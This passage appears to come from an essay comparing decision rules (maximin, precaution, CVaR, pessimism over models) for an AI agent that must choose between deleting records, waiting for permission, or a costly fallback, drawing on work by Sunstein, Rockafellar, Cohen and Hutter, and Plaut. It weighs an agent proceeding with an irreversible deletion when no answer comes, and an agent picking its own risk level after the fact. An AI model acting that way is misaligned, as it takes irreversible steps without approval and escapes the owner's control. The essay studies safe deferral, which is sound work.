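Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, also limits precaution, but proposes separate principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. When the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For possible catastrophes, they should take special precautions against the worst scenarios.

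In the deletion example, whether a $20 million loss is unacceptable depends on the owner, since it would bankrupt a small firm but do little damage to a large one. The condition about gains holds better than one might expect. An agent that never deletes without an answer can still wait for one and fall back if none comes. With the 89-hour limit from the previous section, this plan costs $1,859 on average, compared with $1,656 for the plan that deletes after 14 hours. The owner pays only about $200 more per request to avoid ever losing the records because a request went unanswered. This comparison uses probabilities only for reply times. The agent gets new evidence about those every time it asks a question, whereas evidence about harm is much scarcer.

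An agent using maximin would reject this plan because it can cost $149,000 ($89,000 for waiting and $60,000 for the fallback). It would instead fall back at once, at an average cost of $60,000. Gardiner's principle is meant to guard against the destruction of the records, which both plans prevent, while maximin also guards against an hourly bill that the owner could afford. So an agent can take the principle seriously without using maximin for the rest of its decision.

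### Where the limits come from

Without the limits of $20 million and 30 days, both waiting and proceeding have an unlimited worst cost and an unlimited worst regret. The fallback is still best under both rules because its cost is finite, but an agent without a fallback could not use either rule to choose between deleting the records now and waiting indefinitely.

The choice of limits can also reverse the decision. If an answer always comes in less than 60 hours, waiting costs less than $60,000 even at worst, and an agent would wait under either rule. In the example, the chance of getting no answer within 53 hours is about one in 400, and the chance of getting none within 99 hours is one in 1,000. An agent that ignores outcomes rarer than one in 400 would therefore wait, while an agent that ignores only outcomes rarer than one in 1,000 would fall back.

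So a rule meant to work without probabilities still depends on a judgment about which outcomes are too improbable to count. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic has the same problem because, as Sunstein remarks, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. CVaR is a kind of limited worst case with an explicit cutoff, while the pessimistic agent needs a cutoff for which models are plausible.

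### Harsanyi's objection

Suppose the chance that the deletion destroys anything is one in a billion. The worst cost of proceeding is still $20 million, so an agent following the worst-case rule falls back, spending $60,000 to avoid an expected harm of at most two cents.

The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, a person following maximin must take the New York job, however small the chance of a crash and however much they want to go to Chicago. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street. Harsanyi attributes the problem to maximin's violation of continuity. He accepts that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but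 only where maximizing expected utility would do about as well.

Rawls never presented maximin as a rule for every choice. Sunstein quotes him calling it "a rule of thumb" for special circumstances. Deciding whether to fly to Chicago for a better job isn't one of them, because people know roughly how often planes crash and the better job matters a great deal to the person choosing. This reply defends Rawls but leaves maximin with few uses. If maximin applies only when caution means giving up almost nothing, Sunstein observes, the argument for it risks being trivial, and real decisions about climate change or new technology rarely meet that condition.

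Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he defended the standard with reasons that don't depend on the rule. According to Harsanyi, Rawls said in the same paper that maximin was not meant for small-scale cases, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi had imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. He replied that the same problem arises when a country allocates its medical resources, so scale makes no difference. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagreed about moral ideals, not technical questions of decision theory. Whoever was right about justice, Rawls's defense gives little help to an agent deciding on a single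 deletion, which is a small-scale choice under uncertainty.

Critics say that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that their examples supply probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes there are none. An agent that knows the chance of harm is one in a billion faces a risk, and maximin is not meant for decisions of that kind. Sunstein concedes that the objection does apply under what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know only a range for the probability. Maximin is still foolish there if every probability in the range is tiny.

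Most agents would be in that middle position. In the deletion example, the record of fifty deletions was consistent with a chance of harm anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. For such cases Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether the decision would be the same across the whole range. If the average loss is $500,000, proceeding is cheaper than the fallback whenever the chance of harm is below 12%, so the agent can rule out an immediate fallback without knowing the exact chance. If the average loss is $1.1 million, the break-even point drops to 5.5%, which is inside the range, so the analysis no longer settles the decision.

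When break-even analysis fails, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by guarding against it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. He admits that pure uncertainty is rare, but thinks some important problems come close to it.

### When delay also does damage

In the deletion example, precaution favors the fallback because it leaves the records intact. It favors neither option for the previous section's agent, which is waiting for permission to shut down a leaking server. Shutting the server down could destroy data that exists nowhere else, and leaving it running could expose every customer's private details. Both harms are irreversible, and either could be catastrophic. A principle that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic result therefore forbids shutting the server down and,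 by the same reasoning, leaving it on.

Buchak notes a standard criticism of the strong precautionary principle, that it ignores the risk of harm in every policy. Sunstein makes the same point about regulators, who may want to put off a decision until they know more. In a pandemic, delay can lead to many deaths, and regulators can't calculate the harm of waiting without the information they are waiting for.

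Maximin still applies to the leaking server, since the agent can compare the two worst cases and choose the less bad one. But that choice depends on two guesses about extreme outcomes, and a small change in either can reverse it. Gardiner's version doesn't apply, because it requires an option that guarantees an acceptable result, and the agent has none. This restriction makes Gardiner's version more defensible than maximin, but it can guide an agent only when somebody has arranged a safe fallback beforehand.

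## The case for limiting the average of the worst outcomes

The worst-case rule requires someone to decide which outcomes are too improbable to count, and in the deletion example a small change in that cutoff reversed the agent's choice. CVaR also has a cutoff, here the worst 1% of outcomes, but it averages the outcomes beyond the cutoff instead of discarding them. Nobody has to name the largest possible loss, because the average can include a loss of any size. Each loss is weighted by its probability, so a remote chance of disaster doesn't determine the choice by itself.

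### Value-at-risk and the losses beyond it

CVaR builds on value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that also appears in international banking regulations. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define the value-at-risk at level *β* as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability *β*. CVaR is the average of the losses above that amount, so it is never the smaller of the two. If *X* is the cost of an option,

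VaRᵦ(*X*) = the smallest *z* for which P(*X* ≤ *z*) ≥ *β*

CVaRᵦ(*X*) = E[*X* | *X* ≥ VaRᵦ(*X*)]

In the deletion example, the chance that proceeding costs more than *z* dollars is 2% × (100,000/*z*)^1.25, for any *z* above 100,000. This chance is 1% when *z* is 100,000 × 2^0.8, so the 99% value-at-risk is about $174,000. For a Pareto distribution with tail index *b*, the average loss above any point *z* is *z* × *b*/(*b* − 1), which here is 5*z*. The CVaR of proceeding is therefore about $871,000, although its average cost is $10,000. The safe fallback costs $60,000 in every outcome, so its CVaR is also $60,000. If these are the only two options, an agent that minimizes expected cost deletes the records, and an agent that minimizes CVaR calls off the job.

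Value-at-risk does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (Miller and Yang, 2015) describes this as a common criticism. If the tail index of the losses were 1.1 instead of 1.25, the value-at-risk of proceeding would rise by only 8%, to $188,000, while the CVaR would more than double, to about $2.1 million. At an index of 1 or below, both the CVaR and the average are infinite. At the 98% level, the value-at-risk of proceeding is zero, because 98% of deletions destroy nothing that anyone needs. An agent that minimized value-at-risk at that level would delete the records at once, however large the possible loss.

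The definition of CVaR needs care when many outcomes have exactly the same cost, as the harmless deletions do. At the 95% level, value-at-risk is again zero. Averaging every outcome that costs zero or more gives $10,000, which is the average of all outcomes. Averaging only the outcomes that cost more than zero gives $500,000, which covers the worst 2% instead of the worst 5%. The correct calculation averages the 2% that go wrong with enough harmless deletions to make up the other 3%, which gives $200,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev left this complication out of their first paper and addressed it in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

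### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a way to calculate CVaR without finding the value-at-risk first:

CVaRᵦ(*X*) = min over *η* of { *η* + E[max(0, *X* − *η*)] / (1 − *β*) }

One can think of *η* as a reserve that the owner of the records sets aside. The owner pays the reserve for certain, and is also charged for the expected cost above it, multiplied by 1/(1 − *β*), which is 100 at the 99% level. If the reserve is too small, the charge for the excess is high. If it is too large, the reserve itself costs more than it saves. CVaR is the lowest total the owner can reach. For proceeding, the totals are:

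| Reserve | Expected cost above the reserve | Reserve plus 100 times the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | $8,000 | $900,000 |
| $174,110 | $6,964 | $871,000 |
| $300,000 | $6,079 | $908,000 |
| $500,000 | $5,350 | $1,035,000 |

The reserve that minimizes the total is the value-at-risk, so the calculation produces both the value-at-risk and the average of the worst outcomes. The total is also a convex function of the reserve, so a search for the lowest point can't get stuck at a false one. Value-at-risk is harder to minimize because it can have several local minima when calculated from a sample of scenarios. An agent with a log of past costs could replace the expectation with the average over the log, and the calculation often reduces to linear programming, a standard method that handles large problems.

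Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that if losses follow a normal distribution and the investor must earn a fixed average return, minimizing value-at-risk, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio. The three measures can lead to different choices when losses are lopsided, as in the deletion example.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Stated for costs, they are:

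- If one option never costs more than another, its risk is no higher (monotonicity).
- Adding a certain $1,000 to an option raises its risk by $1,000 (translation).
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk (positive homogeneity).
- The risk of two options taken together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

Value-at-risk can fail the last one. Suppose the chance of harm were 1% instead of 2%, and the agent wanted to delete two unrelated sets of records. At the 99% level, the value-at-risk of each deletion is zero, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is almost 2%, and the value-at-risk of the pair is $174,000. A company that capped value-at-risk could therefore approve each deletion separately but forbid the two together. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that without this kind of property,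 dividing a portfolio into ever smaller pieces may be advantageous. An agent could do the same by splitting a dangerous job into steps that each look free of risk. The CVaR of each deletion is $500,000 and that of the pair is $872,000, so splitting the job doesn't hide the risk when the company uses CVaR.

Another common approach adds a safety margin to the average, such as one standard deviation. This fails monotonicity. Suppose a second fallback costs $60,000 nine times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time. It can never cost more than the ordinary fallback, but its average is $54,000 and its standard deviation is $18,000, so it scores $72,000 and ranks as worse than the ordinary one. The rule also can't be used to decide on the deletion, because that loss has infinite variance.

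According to Rockafellar, when Artzner and colleagues proposed the properties that define coherence, essentially nobody had identified a coherent measure of practical importance, and CVaR was the first good example. Coherence is a strong reason to prefer CVaR to value-at-risk, but not to the other rules for the unanswered request, because the plain average and the worst case are coherent too. Rockafellar also gives an example of a coherent measure that nobody should use, a rule that picks one possible future and ignores all the others.

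Rockafellar reports that critics have also questioned one of the four properties, positive homogeneity, and he gives a wider definition that leaves it out. For a firm that can survive a $2 million loss but not a $20 million one, the larger loss could be much more than ten times as bad. CVaR doesn't reflect that, since it counts every dollar in the tail equally. An owner who wants to account for it can score the losses first, as in the expected-cost rule, and then take the CVaR of the scores.

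### An adversary who can change the odds

CVaR can also be written as a worst case over probabilities. A theorem that Rockafellar presents shows that every coherent measure in Artzner and colleagues' sense equals the highest expected cost across some set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR the formula is

CVaRᵦ(*X*) = max E[*Q* × *X*], over all *Q* with 0 ≤ *Q* ≤ 1/(1 − *β*) and E[*Q*] = 1

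Here *Q* is the factor that multiplies each outcome's probability. At the 99% level, an adversary trying to maximize the option's expected cost may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 100, as long as the probabilities still sum to 100%. The adversary's best choice is to apply the full factor to the worst 1% of outcomes, which raises their total probability to 100% and reduces the probability of every other outcome to zero.

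When the agent considers proceeding, the adversary ensures that the deletion destroys something needed and that the loss exceeds the median of $174,000. When it considers waiting, the adversary ensures that nobody answers in the first 20.5 hours.

Although CVaR starts from a single distribution, it gives some protection if that distribution is wrong. If the true chance of harm is 8% and not 2%, the estimate is off by a factor of four, and CVaR at the 99% level already allows for much larger errors than that. But it allows only for probabilities being multiplied, so if the model leaves out a possibility altogether, such as that deleting the records also breaks the billing system, its probability stays at zero at every level.

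The adversary also picks the distortion separately for each option. No single distribution within the factor of 100 gives both proceeding and waiting expected costs equal to their CVaRs, so the agent is comparing the two options under different distributions. This may not bother someone who reads CVaR as an attitude to risk, but it is stranger for someone who reads it as doubt about the probabilities, because that doubt should be the same for both options.

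### From the average to the worst case

At level 0, the largest permitted factor is 1, so the adversary can't change anything and CVaR equals the average cost. As the level approaches 100%, the largest permitted factor grows without limit and CVaR approaches the worst possible cost.

| Level | Largest factor | CVaR of proceeding | CVaR of waiting until somebody answers | Lowest, with the fallback at $60,000 |
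|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 | Wait |
| 75% | 4 | $40,000 | $6,600 | Wait |
| 90% | 10 | $100,000 | $12,900 | Wait |
| 95% | 20 | $200,000 | $21,100 | Wait |
| 99% | 100 | $871,000 | $63,600 | Fall back |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $5.5 million | $299,000 | Fall back |

The best argument for CVaR is that it falls between expected cost and maximin. When the chance of harm is below 1%, the CVaR of proceeding at the 99% level is exactly 100 times the expected harm. The agent therefore proceeds only if the chance of harm is below 0.12%, compared with 12% under expected cost. But the one-in-a-billion chance of a $20 million loss, which made the agent fall back under maximin, has a CVaR of at most $2, so the agent deletes the records.

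Rockafellar argues against the plain average because averages suit long-running operations where good and bad results cancel out. He asks who would be satisfied if a building were safe, or a company avoided bankruptcy, only on average. A defender of expected cost would answer that the owner should use a penalty function that rises faster than the loss. Rockafellar objects to methods of this kind because it is hard to predict how a given penalty function will affect the resulting costs. A level of 99% is easier to explain to the owner of the records than a penalty function.

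CVaR has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count outcomes outside the tail. At the 99% level, the agent prefers the fallback, which has a CVaR of $60,000, to waiting, which has a CVaR of $63,600. But waiting costs only $2,000 on average, and few owners would want the agent to spend an extra $58,000 on average to reduce its CVaR by $3,600.

A weighted average of the plain average and CVaR avoids the problem, and Rockafellar shows that a mixture of coherent measures is also coherent. In the deletion example, a 6% weight on CVaR is enough to make the fallback better than proceeding, and waiting is better than both until the weight on CVaR passes 94%. The agent could instead choose the option with the lowest average cost among those whose CVaR stays below a limit. A limit of $100,000 rules out proceeding, and the agent waits because waiting costs less on average than the fallback.

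### The wait has a tail too

Waiting can turn out very badly, so CVaR won't necessarily make an agent more patient, even though it puts so much emphasis on the harm from acting. Suppose the agent has no fallback and can only proceed or wait until somebody answers, however long that takes.

After *s* hours of silence, the mean remaining wait is 2(1 + *s*) hours. At *s* = 4, a wait of that length costs as much as proceeding, so an agent that minimizes expected cost proceeds after four hours.

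An agent that minimizes CVaR needs the worst 1% of the remaining wait:

1. After *s* hours of silence, the chance that the silence lasts at least another *u* hours is ((1 + *s*)/(1 + *s* + *u*))^1.5.
2. This chance is 1% when 1 + *s* + *u* is 100^(2/3), or 21.54, times (1 + *s*). So the value-at-risk of the remaining wait is 20.54 × (1 + *s*) hours.
3. Someone who has waited that long faces a further mean wait of 2 × 21.54 × (1 + *s*), or 43.09 × (1 + *s*) hours.
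4. The two add up to a CVaR of 63.63 × (1 + *s*) hours, which costs about $63,600 × (1 + *s*).
5. This equals the $871,000 CVaR of proceeding when 1 + *s* is 13.7, so the agent proceeds after about 12.7 hours.

CVaR therefore makes the agent wait about three times as long, and the share of requests that end in deletion without an answer falls from 8.9% to 2.0%. The agent can still delete the records, because the worst waits get longer as the silence continues, while the worst harm from deletion stays the same.

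The delay occurs because the harm has a worse tail than the wait, relative to their averages. At the start, CVaR is 87 times the average for proceeding and 32 times the average for waiting. If the deletion were instead certain to cost $10,000, because somebody would have to rebuild the records by hand, the expected harm would be the same, so an agent that minimizes expected cost would still wait for up to four hours. But the CVaR of proceeding would be only $10,000, compared with $63,600 for waiting, so an agent that uses CVaR, the more cautious rule, would delete the records at once and give the person no time to answer.

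The distribution of reply times matters as much as the distribution of harm. If reply times were memoryless with a mean of 2 hours, the remaining wait would have a value-at-risk of 9.2 hours and a CVaR of 11.2 hours, no matter how long the agent had already waited. Waiting would have a CVaR of $11,200, far below both $871,000 and the $60,000 fallback, so the agent would never stop waiting.

These figures all describe options that the agent starts now and carries through. Plans with a time limit are harder to judge because, as Miller and Yang note, a strategy for tomorrow that minimizes CVaR as calculated today may no longer minimize it when recalculated tomorrow.

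### Who chooses the level

Rockafellar and Uryasev list three commonly used levels: 90%, 95% and 99%. In the table above, the agent waits at the first two and takes the fallback at the third. The switch happens at about 98.9%, so an owner who picked 99% because it is a round number would have chosen the fallback without intending to.

One way to choose the level more carefully is to ask how wrong the probabilities could be, since the level limits how far the adversary can raise them. The record of fifty deletions was consistent with a chance of harm as high as 8%, four times the estimate, and a factor of four corresponds to a level of 75%. At that level, proceeding has a CVaR of $40,000 and is still better than the fallback. The two are equal at a factor of six, or a level of about 83%, which matches the 12% chance of harm from the break-even analysis. Someone who thinks the estimate could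 be too low by more than a factor of six should therefore prefer the fallback.

Another way to choose the level is to ask how often the owner can tolerate a bad outcome. If the agent makes one such decision a week, the worst 1% comes up about once every two years. An owner who could absorb the average loss in those cases might accept a 99% level, and one who couldn't might want a higher one. The two methods can give very different answers, since the first depends on the quality of the evidence and the second on the owner's finances. I expect most owners would find the second more natural, but it protects against bad estimates only as much as the chosen level happens to.

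Whichever method is used, the owner should choose the level, not the agent, because the owner bears the loss. The owner must also choose it before the request goes out. An agent that could set the level afterwards could use the same figures to justify either deletion or the fallback, since a level of 80% would favor deletion and a level of 85% would favor the fallback.

### Testing deployed agents

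*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes CVaR in a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment and comes mainly from researchers at Scale AI. The procedure tests the agent together with a policy for when a person steps in. It finds the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target on one set of cases, then checks that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it.

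The case study covers 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. Answers with low stated confidence go to a clinician. Two systems had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's.

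The standard test treats all failures alike, so a deleted archive counts the same as a typing error. For work where failures differ in severity, Chatrath and colleagues add an optional limit on CVaR. The company defines a loss for each case, a CVaR level, and the highest CVaR it will tolerate. The test calculates CVaR from the held-out cases with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, then recalculates it on many random resamples of those cases to see how much it varies. The policy passes only if a high estimate from that range is below the limit. The company must set the loss, level, limit and degree of confidence before it sees the results, and it may not adjust them to get a policy through.

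Chatrath and colleagues warn that the estimate can be imprecise because so few cases fall in the tail. Their clinical study held out 375 cases, so the worst 1% is fewer than four. They therefore have the test report the number of observations in the tail. If there are too few for a precise estimate, the verdict should be insufficient evidence, and the company should not loosen the limit.

The warning matters for the deletion example. Losses above $10 million make up 36% of the CVaR of proceeding, but only about 2% of samples of 375 deletions would contain even one such loss. Resampling can't correct for this, since it only reuses the cases in the sample. A policy could pass comfortably because the largest losses never occurred during the test.

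The test also depends on the reviewers' success rate, speed and cost, which the company has to assume where nobody has measured them. In the clinical study, lowering the assumed success rate of review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review from 53% to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of 496 policies qualified only by sending every case to a person.

A reviewer who doesn't answer is a further problem. If the loss for each case leaves out the harm from waiting, the agent can pass by sending every hard case to a person and waiting for days. If the loss includes that harm but uses the average reply time, it misses the longest waits, which in the deletion example are enough to make the agent give up on an answer. Chatrath and colleagues recommend sampling uncertain facts about review together with the cases, or else reporting that the result depends on what was assumed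 about them. For an agent that asks permission, the sample would need to include actual reply times and the requests that nobody answered.

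## The case for pessimism about what the agent does not know

Suppose the agent knows from the record of thousands of similar deletions that the chance of destroying something needed is 1.475%. Suppose instead that it has two plausible models of the world. One puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and the other at 20%, and the evidence so far gives them weights of 95% and 5%. The weighted average is also 1.475%. The expected-cost rule and CVaR treat the two situations alike because both start from the averaged distribution, while a pessimistic agent treats them differently.

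| Rule | Cost of proceeding if the chance is known | Cost of proceeding with two plausible models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $7,375 | $7,375 |
| CVaR at 99% | $682,000 | $682,000 |
| Pessimism over both models | $7,375 | $100,000 |

A risk-averse agent guards against bad luck under a model it accepts, while a pessimistic agent guards against having the wrong model. When the chance of a loss is known, the pessimistic agent would rather delete the records than pay $60,000 for the fallback, even though a loss could cost tens of millions. When two models are plausible, it prefers the fallback, because one model it can't rule out puts the expected harm of deletion at $100,000. An agent could be both risk-averse and pessimistic by calculating CVaR within each model, but the version here uses the average cost.

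CVaR is also a worst case over distributions, but only over those in which each outcome has at most a fixed multiple of its estimated probability. The pessimist considers the models that the evidence still supports, which can differ widely. Pessimism can therefore account for a harm that has zero probability under the leading model, such as a broken billing system, but only if someone has included a model in which that harm can happen.

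### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent of this kind. At each step it takes an action, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a prior weight on each model in a possibly infinite list. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A model's predictions can depend on the whole history, so the agent never needs to see the same situation twice.

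The agent also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is already known to be safe. It keeps a second set of weights over models of how the mentor behaves. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent ranks the models by weight and adds them to a set, starting with the heaviest, until their total weight exceeds a chosen share, here called the coverage.
2. For each policy it could follow, it calculates the expected future reward under every model in the set and keeps the lowest figure. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
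3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The last step is needed because pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new. Without a mentor, the agent would never see the results of the actions it avoids.

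Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, but only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. They assume that the true world is on the list of models, the mentor's behavior is on the other list, and the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive minimum. Rewards also have fixed limits, so the deletion example would fit only if its loss were capped, for example at the $20 million used earlier.

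The agent can also do better than its mentor, so pessimism isn't just copying the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Events without precedent

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the event is a deletion from this archive, and imagine a twin of the real world that behaves identically until someone deletes something from the archive, after which every reward is zero forever. Until then, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can separate them and the ratio of their weights stays constant. The weight of the true model is also unlikely to fall far, because the chance that it ever drops to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*. With enough coverage,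 the twin therefore probably stays in the set, and any policy that deletes now has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent does something else or, if every option has a pessimistic value of zero, defers to the mentor.

If *w* is the prior weight of the twin, the result is

P(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − coverage)/*w*

The strongest argument for this kind of pessimism is that nobody has to describe the event to the agent or label it as bad, since the owner of the records could not list every way a deletion might go wrong. But the required coverage can be extreme. If *w* is one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires a coverage of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that having the mentor take every action for a period would raise the weight of the true model, and the twin's weight would rise in proportion. If *w* reached 5%, a coverage of 99.95% would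 be enough.

The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the person has approved a deletion from the archive, later deletions have a precedent. A narrower event, such as deleting the payroll files, may still have no precedent, but a twin built around it will usually start with a lower weight. The guarantee also applies only if a computation could identify the event from the agent's past observations and actions and its next action. That history may not show whether somebody still needs the records.

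*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a later agent that also uses its uncertainty about the world to detect when optimizing is risky, and then returns control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent's regret relative to the best mentor is sublinear, so its average shortfall per step shrinks to zero. It also proves that the agent's optimizing policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. Computable approximations remain future work, and Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same problem, because it is practical only when the list of models is very simple.

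### Borrowing answers from similar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids the computation by using similarity instead of weights over models. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all the steps. The average payoff would hide the danger, since an agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 actions has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

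Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps *T* grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of them. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

What allows the agent to learn is an assumption called local generalization. Suppose the mentor has shown the right action for situation *x*′, and the agent now faces situation *x*. Using the old answer instead of asking again changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

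*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

where *L* is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. If the person approved the deletion of last year's server logs, the agent can probably delete this year's. The assumption fails if the agent's description of a situation leaves out something that matters. Two archives could match in size, age and file type, with only one of them under a court order to be kept. In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a similar problem with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat them as very different.

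Similarity alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose *L* is 1 and the agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections, but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds 1 in 40,000, on average, to the chance of catastrophe. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

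Plaut and colleagues get a better result when the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn, as defined by standard measures of complexity. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It asks the mentor at random with a small probability, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. Mistakes are rare because the algorithm learns the pattern, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from those that remain.

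Both regret and the share of steps with a question then approach zero, but slowly. In the 2025 paper, the number of questions grows at most like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this allows about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. The 2024 bound is looser, at about 720,000 for ten features. With ten features, an agent near either limit would have to ask about more than half of its actions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that, when there are many features, their bounds barely improve on asking every time, and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could help.

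The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and explains why this is impossible without help. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent chooses between two untried actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent cannot tell which is which until it is too late. Many earlier guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Others judge the agent only on the states it reaches, so an agent in Hell gets a perfect score because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

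### When the mentor does not answer

In all three papers, the mentor answers at once. In Cohen and Hutter's paper, the mentor chooses the action in the same step that the agent defers. In the 2024 paper, the agent receives the mentor's action in the same round, and in the 2025 paper, the agent sees the answer before choosing what to do. None of the models includes a reply time, a penalty for waiting, or an unanswered request.

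Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee can partly hold when the mentor doesn't answer. If the agent then does something that doesn't cause the event, the event still hasn't happened, and the argument for the next step is unchanged. If the agent proceeds, the guarantee may fail, because one reason for deferring is that every option has a pessimistic value of zero, and then nothing rules out the action that causes the event. When the agent defers only because the mentor seems likely to earn more, it can follow its own policy and keep the guarantee. Their performance guarantee doesn't hold without the mentor's answers, since the agent depends on the mentor to show it the results of actions it won't try.

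A very pessimistic agent may not be able to use the safe fallback either. If it has never called off a job, its list of models includes a twin world in which calling one off leads to zero reward forever. The same applies to waiting longer than it has ever waited. If the list includes enough of these worlds, every option has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent can only defer to someone who isn't there. One practical remedy is to rehearse the fallback while the person is present, so that the agent has seen it work. Another is to use a known-safe policy as the mentor. Because that policy is a program, it always responds, but it can't provide information about whether anybody needs the records.

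Silence harms Plaut and colleagues' agents most in unfamiliar situations. The agent asks because no earlier answer is close enough to use, so when no reply comes, there is only a weak limit on the damage a wrong guess can do. Unanswered questions also leave the agent fewer answers to learn from. Since too few answers can make catastrophe almost certain, an agent that guesses whenever its mentor is silent may lose its protection against catastrophe even if it asks often enough.

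The 2025 paper ends by acknowledging that a mentor may not always be available and proposing research on cautious learning without one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. An algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Plaut's algorithm therefore acts to learn only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, roughly when the situation isn't too unfamiliar. When a request goes unanswered, abstaining amounts to taking the fallback, which prevents an irreversible deletion but costs $60,000 each time in the example.

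### A limit on the chance of harm

Pessimism can also be used to check actions that another system proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive upper limits on the true chance that an action causes harm. A guardrail can then reject any action whose limit is too high, without a mentor.

They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, one of whom is right. Averaging their opinions fails if the right member is in the minority. The committee's highest prediction of harm, however, is always at least as high as the truth. In practice the evidence doesn't support every theory equally, so the method ignores those with too little weight.

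One of the guardrail's two versions assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It uses the prediction of the model with the highest product of weight and predicted chance of harm. In the deletion example, these products are 0.475% for the first model (95% × 0.5%) and 1% for the second (5% × 20%), so the limit is 20%. After enough observations, this limit is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the result doesn't include the number of observations needed.

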